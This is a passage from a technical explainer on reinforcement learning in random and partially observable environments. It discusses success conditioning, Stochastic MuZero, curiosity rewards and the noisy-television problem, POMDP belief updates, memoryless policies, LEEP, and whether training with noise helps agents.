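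Q-learning and similar methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target, although they have stability problems with large networks. Methods that set a target return can struggle even when the environment is deterministic. In one of the paper's examples, good episodes are so rare that finding a useful target takes around 10^(H/2) samples.

### Better labels for success

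The even split in the last example is still a large improvement on the recorded policy, which averaged only 0.02. More generally, Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if success is a yes-or-no event and the agent imitates the successful episodes exactly, its success rate never falls below that of the policy that produced them.

The gain from imitation depends on how much the choice of action affects the success rate. For two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, chosen equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Russo shows that the relative improvement from changing the policy in a single state equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. When the method fails, it is because it hardly changes the policy.

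The long shot is consistent with this, even though imitation lowered the average return there from 0.5 to 0.01. "Success" meant a return of exactly 1, and imitation raised the rate of such returns from 0.5% to 1%. The aim, however, was a high average return.

Russo's remedy is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. An option's expected success rate then equals its average rescaled return. The steady option now counts as a success 99% of the time and the long shot 1% of the time, so the agent takes the steady option 99% of the time and averages a return of 0.98.

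When no target worked, returns are already 0 or 1, so the new labels change nothing. A second round does help if the improved agent collects new episodes, choosing evenly between the options. Imitating the successes in those episodes then leads to the good option 99% of the time. An agent limited to the original recordings can't collect new episodes.

The remedy can also be slower than a cutoff. In another of Russo's examples, one option reliably yields about 0.9, while 99 others average 0.5 but usually yield close to 0 or 1. A moderately high cutoff picks out the reliable option faster than the random labels, but a very high one favours the volatile options and makes the agent worse than before. The proofs concern exact imitation, and the paper mostly leaves aside errors from limited data.

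Developers of language models use the same idea when they sample many answers and train the model on the good ones. Russo points out that lucky transitions can't mislead the model in that case, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text.

In driving, the same turn may be safe or dangerous depending on what another driver does. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) presents UNREST, a method that uses a target return only where chance has little effect. UNREST trains two networks to forecast the return. One receives the history up to the car's last action, and the other also receives the state that followed. If the two forecasts differ a lot, chance had a large effect at that step.

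UNREST uses this measure to divide each recorded drive into predictable and uncertain sections. In predictable sections, the target covers only the rewards up to the next uncertain moment. In uncertain sections, the policy has no target and imitates the recorded expert. In the CARLA driving simulator, UNREST improved the driving score over strong baselines by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones. Unlike ESPER, it does not need to predict the environment, but it relies on good recorded driving in the situations where chance matters most.

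### World models with too few outcomes

An agent can also learn a world model, which predicts what follows an action, and then plan with it or train a policy inside it. Errors in the model about chance carry over into the plan. On the route beside the cliff, a detour was worth taking once the agent slipped on more than about 1.3% of steps. A model that predicts only the most likely result of each step never predicts a slip, so plans made with it follow the edge even if the agent slips on 10% of steps.

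Barsainyan and colleagues tested two agents of this kind, DreamerV3 and STORM, with the types of randomness in their STORI benchmark. Both agents use networks that can represent several possible outcomes, so they could in principle learn the true range. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on four Atari games. The scores are averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes:

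| Game | Agent | Normal game | 30% random actions | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Breakout | STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | DreamerV3 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| Boxing | STORM | 86.2 | 29.5 | 54.7 |
| Gopher | DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 |
| Gopher | STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 |
| Bank Heist | DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 |
| Bank Heist | STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 |

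The random events differed between games. In these Breakout runs, a block survived a hit 25% of the time. In Boxing, the two fighters occasionally swapped colours, and in Bank Heist the player's car had a 0.1% chance per step of jumping to another city.

According to the paper's text, random events reduced performance on Breakout to 15% of the baseline, but its table lists 23% for DreamerV3 and 68% for STORM. (Random actions reduced DreamerV3 to 14%, so the text may describe the wrong test.) Some of the loss is unrelated to learning, because a hit that doesn't count earns no points. An agent that played as well as before would keep roughly 75% of its score, which is not far above STORM's 68%. DreamerV3 lost far more, but the size of its drop is uncertain because its normal score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42.

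Barsainyan and colleagues tested the models directly by repeating a single action for 1,000 steps in Bank Heist, with and without the random jumps. The jumps raised the variance of the game's states by 299 in the DreamerV3 test and by 324 in the STORM test, but the models' predicted variance rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively. They describe this as underestimating variance "by 300×", but 300 is a difference between two variances, not a ratio.

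This test probably overstates the problem. The car has a 0.1% chance of jumping at each step, and after a jump the screen shows a different city for the rest of the run. If the variance covers all the states in the run, it includes this lasting change of scene, which even a perfect prediction of the next step would not include, since the car almost always stays in the same city. The models may still be far too confident, but it is hard to tell by how much.

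The evidence also doesn't show that narrow predictions lead to poor play. The variance test used Bank Heist, where DreamerV3's average score rose under random events. Random events lowered its score most, in relative terms, on Breakout, where nobody measured the variance of its predictions.

High scores under randomness can also mislead. When the benchmark hid the city blocks in Bank Heist most of the time, DreamerV3 averaged 850, compared with 562 in the normal game. It had learned to stay near the city gates and rob the closest banks, which avoided most of the difficulty. On Gopher, its score of 11,334 under random events had a standard deviation of 14,761, and Barsainyan and colleagues attribute it to a quirk in how the benchmark cancels rewards. Because the tests covered only two agents, with three runs each and short training, they are better evidence that randomness can hurt these agents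 than of how much it hurts them.

### Planning with chance nodes

DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. The model predicts a single result for each action, so MuZero in effect searches for a good fixed sequence of actions. That works in Go, but in 2048 the best next move depends on where the new tile appears. In the full 16-cell game, the new tile is a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). If a slide leaves six cells empty, it can therefore lead to twelve different boards.

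The research paper *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* extends the program to such games under the name Stochastic MuZero. Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, a blog post with the same title by one of the developers, describes how it splits each step in two:

1. The action leads to an afterstate, which is the situation after the move but before chance has acted. In 2048 this is the board after the slide and before the new tile.
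2. A chance outcome, drawn with a probability that the model predicts, leads from the afterstate to the next state.

The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node, the search picks actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. At a chance node, it draws an outcome according to the predicted probabilities, so it can't simply choose a lucky one. In the gambling game, a search that could choose the outcome as well as the action would value the first gamble at 1, whereas drawing the outcome at random gives an average close to the true value of −2.5.

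The program has to learn what the chance outcomes are. During training, a network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what actually happened next, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. In backgammon it learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go it learned only one, and it played as well as the original MuZero.

On 2048, Stochastic MuZero scored far higher than MuZero. Schrittwieser also reports that it beat the best earlier programs, even though it had to learn the rules of the game and they were given them. Guei more cautiously calls its results comparable to those of other strong learning programs. Guei's own program averaged 625,377 points, the highest of any learning-based program at the time, but it searches with the game's known rules, including the true probabilities, which nobody knows for most problems outside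 games.

Researchers still use the method. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a later version that trains more efficiently and keeps the alternating tree and the learned model, which estimates the possible chance outcomes and their probabilities.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

When rewards are rare, an agent may need another reason to explore. A common method gives the agent a curiosity reward equal to the error of a model that predicts what the agent will see next. A large error suggests that the agent has found something new. As the model learns, the error shrinks and the agent moves on.

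Rewarding an agent for its prediction error assumes that the error will shrink. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. Suppose also that a new corridor gives an error of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later one. The corridor is more rewarding at first, but its total reward can never exceed 2, whereas the screen gives 25 over 100 steps. An agent that maximises this reward will end up in front of the screen. Prediction error combines epistemic uncertainty, which exploring can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't.

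Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a television showing random pictures into a simulated 3D environment. *See, Hear, Explore* (Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta, 2020) explains that the pictures keep the prediction error high, so a curious agent earns a large reward for staring at the television. The paper calls this the couch-potato problem.

Some remedies reward the agent only for uncertainty that learning can remove. One trains several models on the same task from different starting points and sets the curiosity reward equal to their disagreement. In front of the random screen, all the models eventually predict 0.5. Their predictions are still wrong at every step, but they agree, so the reward disappears. Another remedy rewards improvement in the predictions, which also stops once the model has learned all it can.

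Dean and colleagues reward the agent for finding new combinations of sight and sound, without predicting the future. A network learns to tell whether an image and a sound occurred together or the sound came from another moment. For each real pair, the agent's reward is −ln D, where D is the network's estimate of the probability that the image and sound belong together. A familiar pair with D = 0.95 gives a reward of 0.05, and a surprising one with D = 0.1 gives 2.3.

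Suppose pressing a button plays one of three sounds at random. A model that predicts the sound will be right only a third of the time, however long it trains, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by pressing the button. The network D only has to learn that any of the three sounds can follow a press, after which pressing the button earns the agent almost no reward.

The method outperformed prediction error on 8 of 12 Atari games and disagreement on 9. The agents trained for 200 million frames on the curiosity reward alone, and Dean and colleagues used the game score only to evaluate them. They had excluded games with no sound or with background music.

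The failures mostly come from the soundtrack. In Q\*bert, every hop makes the same noise, so D learns the pairing quickly and the agent soon stops being rewarded for hopping, which is how the game is won. Space Invaders has a regular background beat that doesn't match anything on the screen. If D can only guess, the reward is about −ln 0.5 = 0.69 whatever the agent does, and so doesn't guide exploration.

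In Alien, crossing quickly from one side of the screen to the other triggers a sound after a short delay. The delay made the sound hard to match with the picture, so the reward stayed high and the agent kept crossing back and forth.

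## Acting without seeing the whole state

In Alien, by the time the sound played, the screen no longer showed what had caused it. Many agents have the same difficulty with their main task, because the latest observation leaves out something they need to know. A single image of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving, and a delayed sensor reading shows a robot's earlier position.

### Keeping a belief up to date

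*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot with a map of a large office building but unreliable wheels and sensors. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the fourth or seventh floor, without knowing which floor. A single best guess with a margin of error can't express that, so the robot needs a probability for every place it might be.

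A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function O(o|s′,a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. If the agent's belief gives state s the probability b(s), then after action a and observation o the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) · Σ_s P(s′|s,a) · b(s) / P(o|a,b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o|a,b), the overall chance of the observation, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

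Kaelbling and colleagues apply this to a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look the same. A command to go east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way, and the ends of the row block movement. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary squares, goes east twice, and doesn't see the goal:

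| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Each time the agent moves east without reaching the goal, it becomes more likely that the agent is stuck at the eastern end, because moving east from square 2 would probably have taken it to the goal.

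A correct belief contains everything in the agent's past that helps to predict its future. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is also the best policy for the original problem. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with two states, and updating the belief requires the true probabilities P and O, which a learning agent usually doesn't have.

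The hidden part of the state need not be a position. Suppose an agent on Frozen Lake sees which cell it is in but can't tell whether the ice is dry, so that every move goes as commanded, or slippery, so that only one in three does. It starts with even odds. After one move that goes as commanded, the probability of slippery ice is

(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25

After two moves without a slip, the probability that the ice is slippery is 10%, and after n such moves it is 1/(1 + 3ⁿ). A single slip raises it to 100%, because slips never happen on dry ice.

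These numbers hold only if the agent can tell a slip from an intended move. If it pushes left in the top left corner, it always stays put on dry ice, but it also stays put two times in three on slippery ice, because a slide upwards hits the wall too. Staying put therefore lowers the probability of slippery ice only to 40%.

### A deterministic world that looks random

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the other state, while B costs 1 and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. (The paper uses a reward of R, which can be as large as one likes.)

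Nothing in this example is random, but if the agent is equally likely to be in either state and can't tell which, A appears to give 1 or −1 with equal probability, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A's result never varies within a state, so all of this variance comes from confusing the two states, compared with only a quarter of it on the board with hidden ice. More data would only confirm that the two results are equally likely, but remembering the last action and its reward would remove the uncertainty completely.

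On the ice, a move is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because the agent doesn't know whether the ice is slippery or dry. Suppose both kinds of ice are equally likely, and a move scores 1 if it goes as commanded and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the score is then 2/9, and each source of uncertainty contributes half. Once the agent has slipped, it knows the ice is slippery, but its moves are still less predictable than they would be on dry ice.

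### Stuck in a loop

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the latest observation alone, so it must treat all states that look the same in the same way. In Singh and colleagues' example, a fixed memoryless policy can only choose A forever or B forever. At best it earns 1 on the first step, after which it loses 1 on every step. These are the returns with a discount of 0.9:

| Policy | Return |
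|---|---|
| Sees the true state | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 if the first action is wrong, 10 if it is right |
| Picks A or B at random with equal chances | 0 on average |
| Always A, or always B | −8 at best |

Choosing actions by coin toss beats both fixed policies by at least 8, and the gap grows in proportion to the reward. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some fixed policy is always at least as good as any random one. Alternating actions works even better than the coin toss, but the agent must remember its last action.

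A standard textbook example has a corridor of three squares with the goal beyond the third, and each move costs 1. In the middle square the commands are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. All three squares look the same. An agent that always commands right goes back and forth between the first two squares forever, and one that always commands left never leaves the first. If it commands right with probability p, the expected number of moves is

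(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

which is lowest, at about 11.7, when p is about 0.59. An agent that can count its moves commands right, left, right and arrives in three.

Randomising also helps on the lake. Suppose the ice is equally likely to be dry or slippery, with no discounting and no limit on moves. An agent that knew which it was would always reach the goal on dry ice and would reach it 82.4% of the time on slippery ice, averaging 91.2%. The best policy for slippery ice averages 41.2%, because it never reaches the goal on dry ice. The best fixed policy that depends only on the current cell averages 57.7%, since it always succeeds on dry ice but only 15.5% of the time on slippery ice.

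The agent can follow the cautious policy for slippery ice but occasionally take a command from the shortest-path policy in the earlier table. On dry ice it then always reaches the goal eventually, because these occasional commands move it away from any wall where it is stuck. On slippery ice they add some risk, which shrinks as they become rarer, so the average success rate across the two kinds of ice can get as close to 91.2% as desired. However, making them rarer also slows the crossing on dry ice. If they make up 1% of commands, that crossing takes more than 10,000 moves on average.

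*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that, for any rewards, there is a limit to how much randomness a memoryless policy needs, and that this limit depends on how much the states look alike. However, *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

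Ordinary Q-learning is poorly suited to the search because it learns a fixed action for each situation. Singh and colleagues prove that its values still converge if the agent keeps exploring in a fixed way. But those values depend on how often the agent visits each of the states that look alike while exploring, so a different way of exploring can lead to different values, which doesn't happen in an MDP.

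One-step targets cause a further problem. In another of their examples, two squares lead, without any reward, to two different states that look the same, and only one of those states leads on to a reward of 2. A one-step method gives both squares the same value because both lead to the same observation. A target that covers several steps, like the three-step returns that Rainbow normally uses, can include the later reward and so give the squares different values.

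### What memory adds

An agent without a model can't compute a belief, but it can keep some other summary of its past. The simplest is a stack of the last few observations. A recurrent neural network instead keeps a set of numbers that it updates at every step, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes a stretch of recent history as input. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points out that a summary with a finite number of possible values can be counted as part of the observation. Methods for memoryless policies then apply. Adding the last realised action to the state to handle sticky actions was an example of this.

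Even a clock can help an agent that cannot see the whole state. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) use an endless row of cells, some of which look alike. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. Nothing is random, so an agent that remembers its actions always knows where it is and gets a return of 10 with a discount of 0.9. The best memoryless policy that does not change over time gets a reward of 1 twice, then takes the wrong action and returns to the start. It repeats this forever, for a return of 4.02.

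Sinha and colleagues then let the policy repeat a cycle of different rules, so that the same observation can lead to different actions at different times. The best cycle of three steps gives 7.48, five steps give 8.81 and nine give 9.61. A longer cycle can also do worse. Four steps give only 6.18, because a policy that repeats every three steps doesn't fit into a cycle of four. Doubling a cycle's length never lowers the best result, since the agent can go through the shorter cycle twice. Their learning method keeps a separate set of Q-values for each step of the cycle.

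Having enough memory doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to use it. *The act of remembering* (2020) studies agents whose actions include writing to an external memory. It proves that on some problems, a well-known method for memoryless policies never finds the best use of the memory when started from a uniformly random policy, even with perfect value estimates. In the proof, everything the agent could write has the same value at the start, so the method doesn't favour useful notes over useless ones.

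The STORI benchmark from 2025 shows how two recent agents cope when part of a game is hidden. DreamerV3 uses a recurrent network and STORM a transformer. These are their average scores, with the score in the normal game first:

| Game | What the agent can't see | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball, outside one band of the screen | 60.7 → 10.7 | 24.2 → 12.1 |
| Breakout | The left half of the screen, 75% of the time | 60.7 → 3.6 | 24.2 → 6.5 |
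| Breakout | Everything outside a random circle | 60.7 → 1.9 | 24.2 → 4.0 |
| Boxing | The score and the clock | 84.2 → 86.9 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| Boxing | The right half of the screen, 75% of the time | 84.2 → 61.7 | 86.2 → 45.4 |
| Boxing | The opponent, 70% of the time | 84.2 → 56.5 | 86.2 → 52.7 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnels | 3,235 → 1,521 | 3,812 → 936 |
| Bank Heist | The city blocks, 75% of the time | 562 → 850 | 1,016 → 43 |

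Hiding the score and clock in Boxing made almost no difference, since neither affects how to fight. Losing sight of the ball in Breakout hurt performance much more, although an agent could in principle work out the ball's path from where it was last visible. Some agents scored better by playing in ways that required less memory. When the right half of the Boxing screen was often dark, the agents learned to keep the opponent on the left. In Bank Heist, DreamerV3 stayed near the gates, while STORM explored the cities widely and did very badly.

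These tests can't show how much the agents' memory helped, because Barsainyan and colleagues did not run versions of the agents without memory.

The researchers tested the world models' use of earlier observations more directly in Bank Heist. They measured each model's error in predicting the next screen when the city blocks were visible beforehand and when they weren't. They conclude that DreamerV3 depends heavily on a clear view at the start, but the evidence is weak. DreamerV3's average error was 1.15 higher without the clear view, but that average covers only six comparisons, and the difference in one of them was 6.02. The average of the other five is 0.17. STORM's predictions were better without the clear view in five of the six cases, an odd result that the paper doesn't explain.

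### Paying for information

An agent that keeps a belief may take an action only to learn more. The standard example is *Tiger*, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen first, but listening reduces its reward and is sometimes misleading.

Suppose that each listen gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, while finding the treasure gives 10 and meeting the tiger gives −100. Opening a door at once gives −45 on average. After one sound, opening the other door still gives an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds that agree, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. The best rule is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger three more times behind one door than behind the other. This takes 4.2 sounds on average and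 gives an average total reward of 5.2, including the penalties for listening.

A POMDP doesn't need a separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues note that nearly every action both changes the world and gives the agent information, and that the best policy accounts for both effects together. Gathering information is worthwhile when it is expected to increase later reward by more than the reward given up to get it.

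On the lake, the agent can test whether the ice is slippery by pushing against a wall. Suppose it moves down from the start, lands in cell 4 as intended, and now believes there is a 25% chance that the ice is slippery. The next step of the short route is down again, which on slippery ice leads into the neighbouring hole one time in three. Pushing left into the wall is safe. If the agent stays put, the ice is probably dry, and if it slides up or down, the ice is certainly slippery.

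With a discount of 0.99, a push on dry ice wastes one move and lowers the return by about 0.01. On slippery ice, it raises the expected return from at most 0.38 to about 0.50. A push is therefore worthwhile if the probability of slippery ice is above roughly 7%. The agent should push when this probability is 25% and, if it doesn't slide, push again at 10%. If it still doesn't slide, the probability falls to 3.6% and the agent should move down. A memoryless agent can't follow this plan, because it sees the same cell before and after each push.

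### Not knowing which environment it is

The agent on the lake always saw which cell it was in. Either version of the lake would have been an ordinary MDP if the agent had known the transition probabilities. The task became partially observable only because the agent didn't know which version it was in.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited number of environments usually can't see the whole state when it acts in new ones. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right place. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo. If it reads fewer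 than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't know how to read maps in general, and its training data aren't enough to determine how.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as the epistemic POMDP. The training data D leave the agent with a probability P(M|D) for each MDP M that might be the true one. At the start of every episode, the epistemic POMDP draws one M from these probabilities and keeps it until the end. The agent sees the state s but not M, so the full state is the pair (M, s). The expected return of a policy π is the average of its returns in the possible environments:

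J(π) = Σ_M P(M|D) · J_M(π)

They prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is the best one to deploy. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true environment really is a draw from the prior probabilities that the agent started with. If the prior rules out the kind of environment that turns up, the result says nothing about it.
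- The agent has updated those probabilities correctly from its training data.
- The environment stays the same throughout the episode.
- Performance means the return from a single test episode, without further training between episodes.

The hidden M also has to affect which policy is best. If one policy is best in every environment that the data allow, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. But a policy that is best in nearly all of them can still be worse on average than another policy. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −200 per step in the rest. Always taking it gives an average reward of about −1 per step, which is worse than the 0 from never taking it.

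When an agent can't tell which environment it is in, the best action can even be one that isn't optimal in any of them. In one of the paper's examples, a first action gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, a second does the reverse, and a third always gives 0. The third isn't the best choice in either environment, but if both are equally likely, the other two average −0.5, so a memoryless agent should choose the third. An agent that could remember its rewards would do better by trying one of the risky actions once and using the reward to work out which environment it is in.

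### Guessing the same label again

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a small picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. A right guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

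DQN learned to choose one label for each picture. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. Of the two agents compared with it, one guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the test pictures.

Suppose the first guess is right 90% of the time. Repeating a wrong guess gives a return of −20, so DQN's average return is −2. Guessing at random after a mistake raises the average to about −0.9. Eliminating labels raises it to −0.5 even if the agent tries the remaining nine in random order, and higher if it has a good idea of which is next most likely.

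An agent that can't remember its guesses should randomise. If there is no discount and no limit on guesses, the best memoryless policy picks each label with probability proportional to √p(y), where p(y) is the agent's probability for label y. With two labels at 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should guess the first label two thirds of the time. It then makes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities themselves or tossing a fair coin raises the average to 1.0, while an agent with memory averages 0.2.

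Many learning methods reward a policy for being random, usually in every state. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, argues that the randomness should instead reflect how uncertain the agent is about each decision. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of left and right choices in which the goal is at either the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going the same way, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If there are ten choices and the agent also goes the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, it succeeds on only 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%, of attempts.

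### LEEP

Nobody can list every environment that fits the training data for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate the epistemic POMDP with a method called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

1. Draw several random samples from the training levels, with repeats allowed. Each sample stands for one environment that the agent might be in.
2. Train one policy on each sample, using PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly.
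3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the separate policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Use the combined policy on new levels.

Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while another goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. The combined policy takes the highest probability for each action, 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, and rescales them to 0.53 and 0.47. If both policies had gone left with probability 0.9, the combined policy would have too. It is therefore random mainly where the separate policies disagree, which is where the training levels don't determine which action to take.

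The researchers tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically. They used four policies, 200 training levels and five training runs per game. They chose four games on which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on the training levels. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish, where its results varied less between runs. The difference between training and test scores was smaller in all four. (The paper plots these scores as curves and gives no table.)

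With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of a random policy, while LEEP's did not. Further tests on Maze and Heist suggest that the link between the policies matters. Four separate policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. A version of LEEP that averaged the probabilities instead of taking the highest also did worse than standard LEEP.

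The theory behind LEEP gives these results limited support. It guarantees the best policy only for the sampled environments, and the paper acknowledges that four samples are a crude approximation of all the possible environments. The guarantee also requires a very large penalty weight, more than 3,500 with rewards of up to 1, a discount of 0.99 and four policies. The experiments used a weight of 1, which the researchers chose after trying several values on Maze.

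LEEP's policies are also memoryless. In the image task, LEEP could learn to vary its guesses when the label was uncertain, but it couldn't rule out labels it had already tried.

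## Training with random disturbance

LEEP prepares an agent for not knowing which environment it will face. Often the designer at least knows that the environment will be noisy, and can add similar noise during training so that the agent practises under the conditions it will meet. In several experiments, however, agents trained without noise outperformed agents trained with it, even though the tests were noisy.

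The disturbances in these experiments are mostly random. Adversarial training instead looks for the most harmful ones, and domain randomisation varies a simulator's physics between episodes.

### The case for noise and the case against

The shortest-path policy for Frozen Lake usually fails on slippery ice, partly because it has poor commands for cells off its planned route. Slips during training carry the agent into those cells, so it can learn to recover. Slips also expose it to the right transition probabilities, so the values it learns account for the risk of slipping. The agent that Hausknecht and Stone evolved with random actions also coped well with repeated actions.

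The type of noise matters too. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses John Doyle's example from control theory, in which a controller trained in the usual way tolerates only small errors in the model of the system. Stronger random pushes on the system during training make this tolerance even smaller. Randomly changing how the system responds to its input increases the tolerance, but larger changes reduce the reward.

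Noise also makes actions harder to compare. At the junction with faulty steering, a higher fault rate means that the agent needs more attempts to find out that Right is the better choice:

| Fault rate | Goal after choosing Right | Goal after choosing Left | Attempts needed per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 6 |
| 10% | 75% | 35% | 11 |
| 30% | 65% | 45% | 48 |

The last column shows how many attempts it takes for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. After ten attempts at each choice, an agent that trained without steering faults prefers Left less than 1% of the time, while an agent that trained with a 30% fault rate prefers Left about 18% of the time. If both agents then use the faulty steering, the one that trained without faults does better on average.

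Noise can also cause early failures. If it ends an episode with probability 5% at each step, only 0.6% of episodes reach the hundredth step, and the agent gets almost no practice at the later part of the task.

An agent may become too cautious if it trains with stronger noise than it will meet. For the cliff route with a break-even slip probability of 1.3%, an agent trained with 2% slips takes the detour even if it will slip only 1% of the time after training.

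### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compared agents trained with and without noise. The name refers to the idea that a tennis player may learn the basics better on a quiet indoor court. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Look Around!*)

They wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, so that they could list every state and calculate every transition probability. Pac-Man always moves as commanded, but the ghosts move at random even in the version without added noise. With added noise, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is

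(|S| · P(s′|s,a) + δ) / (|S| + Σδ)

where |S| is the number of states. Each possible next state has its own δ, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The program draws new values before every game. Moves that the rules forbid now become possible, so Pac-Man and a ghost may jump to distant corners in a single step.

As printed, the formula makes some probabilities negative. If the program treats those as zero and the game has many states, about 4% of steps are forbidden jumps at low noise and about 17% at high noise.

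The study covers 60 variants of the three games, which differ in their boards and in how the ghosts and the opposing paddle behave. Noise is added in 36 of them. In each comparison, one agent trains in the noisy game and the other trains in the same game without the noise, then both play the noisy game. The agents use Q-learning or Sarsa, with either ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration, which takes actions with higher estimated values more often. They train for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

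On the hardest Pac-Man board, with randomly moving ghosts, agents trained without noise did better than those trained with it, for both learning methods, both exploration rules and both noise levels. They stayed ahead until the scores levelled off. Agents trained without noise also did better on two Pong boards and two Breakout boards, using Sarsa and ε-greedy exploration. Bono and colleagues report "several cases" of this effect but give no overall count. There were exceptions, such as one comparison on the easiest Pac-Man board where agents trained with noise did better. MIT News overstated the finding by describing the effect as occurring "consistently" across games and variations.

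The effect also appeared when the randomness was part of the game. When tested against ghosts that sometimes teleport, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against the teleporting ones. The advantage was smaller in a similar test in Pong.

To explain the results, Bono and colleagues calculated the share of explored state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. When this share was small, the agent trained without noise generally did as well or better. The agent trained with noise did better only when it had tried many pairs that the other had not.

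The rank correlation between this share and the advantage of training with noise was 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in exploration therefore account for only a modest part of the results. They also don't explain why training without noise should be better when both agents have explored the same pairs.

### What is optimal and what an agent learns

The best policy for the noisy game is still the best one to use there. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy in the noisy game, π\* the best policy for that game, and π_noisy and π_clean the policies that the two agents learn. Then

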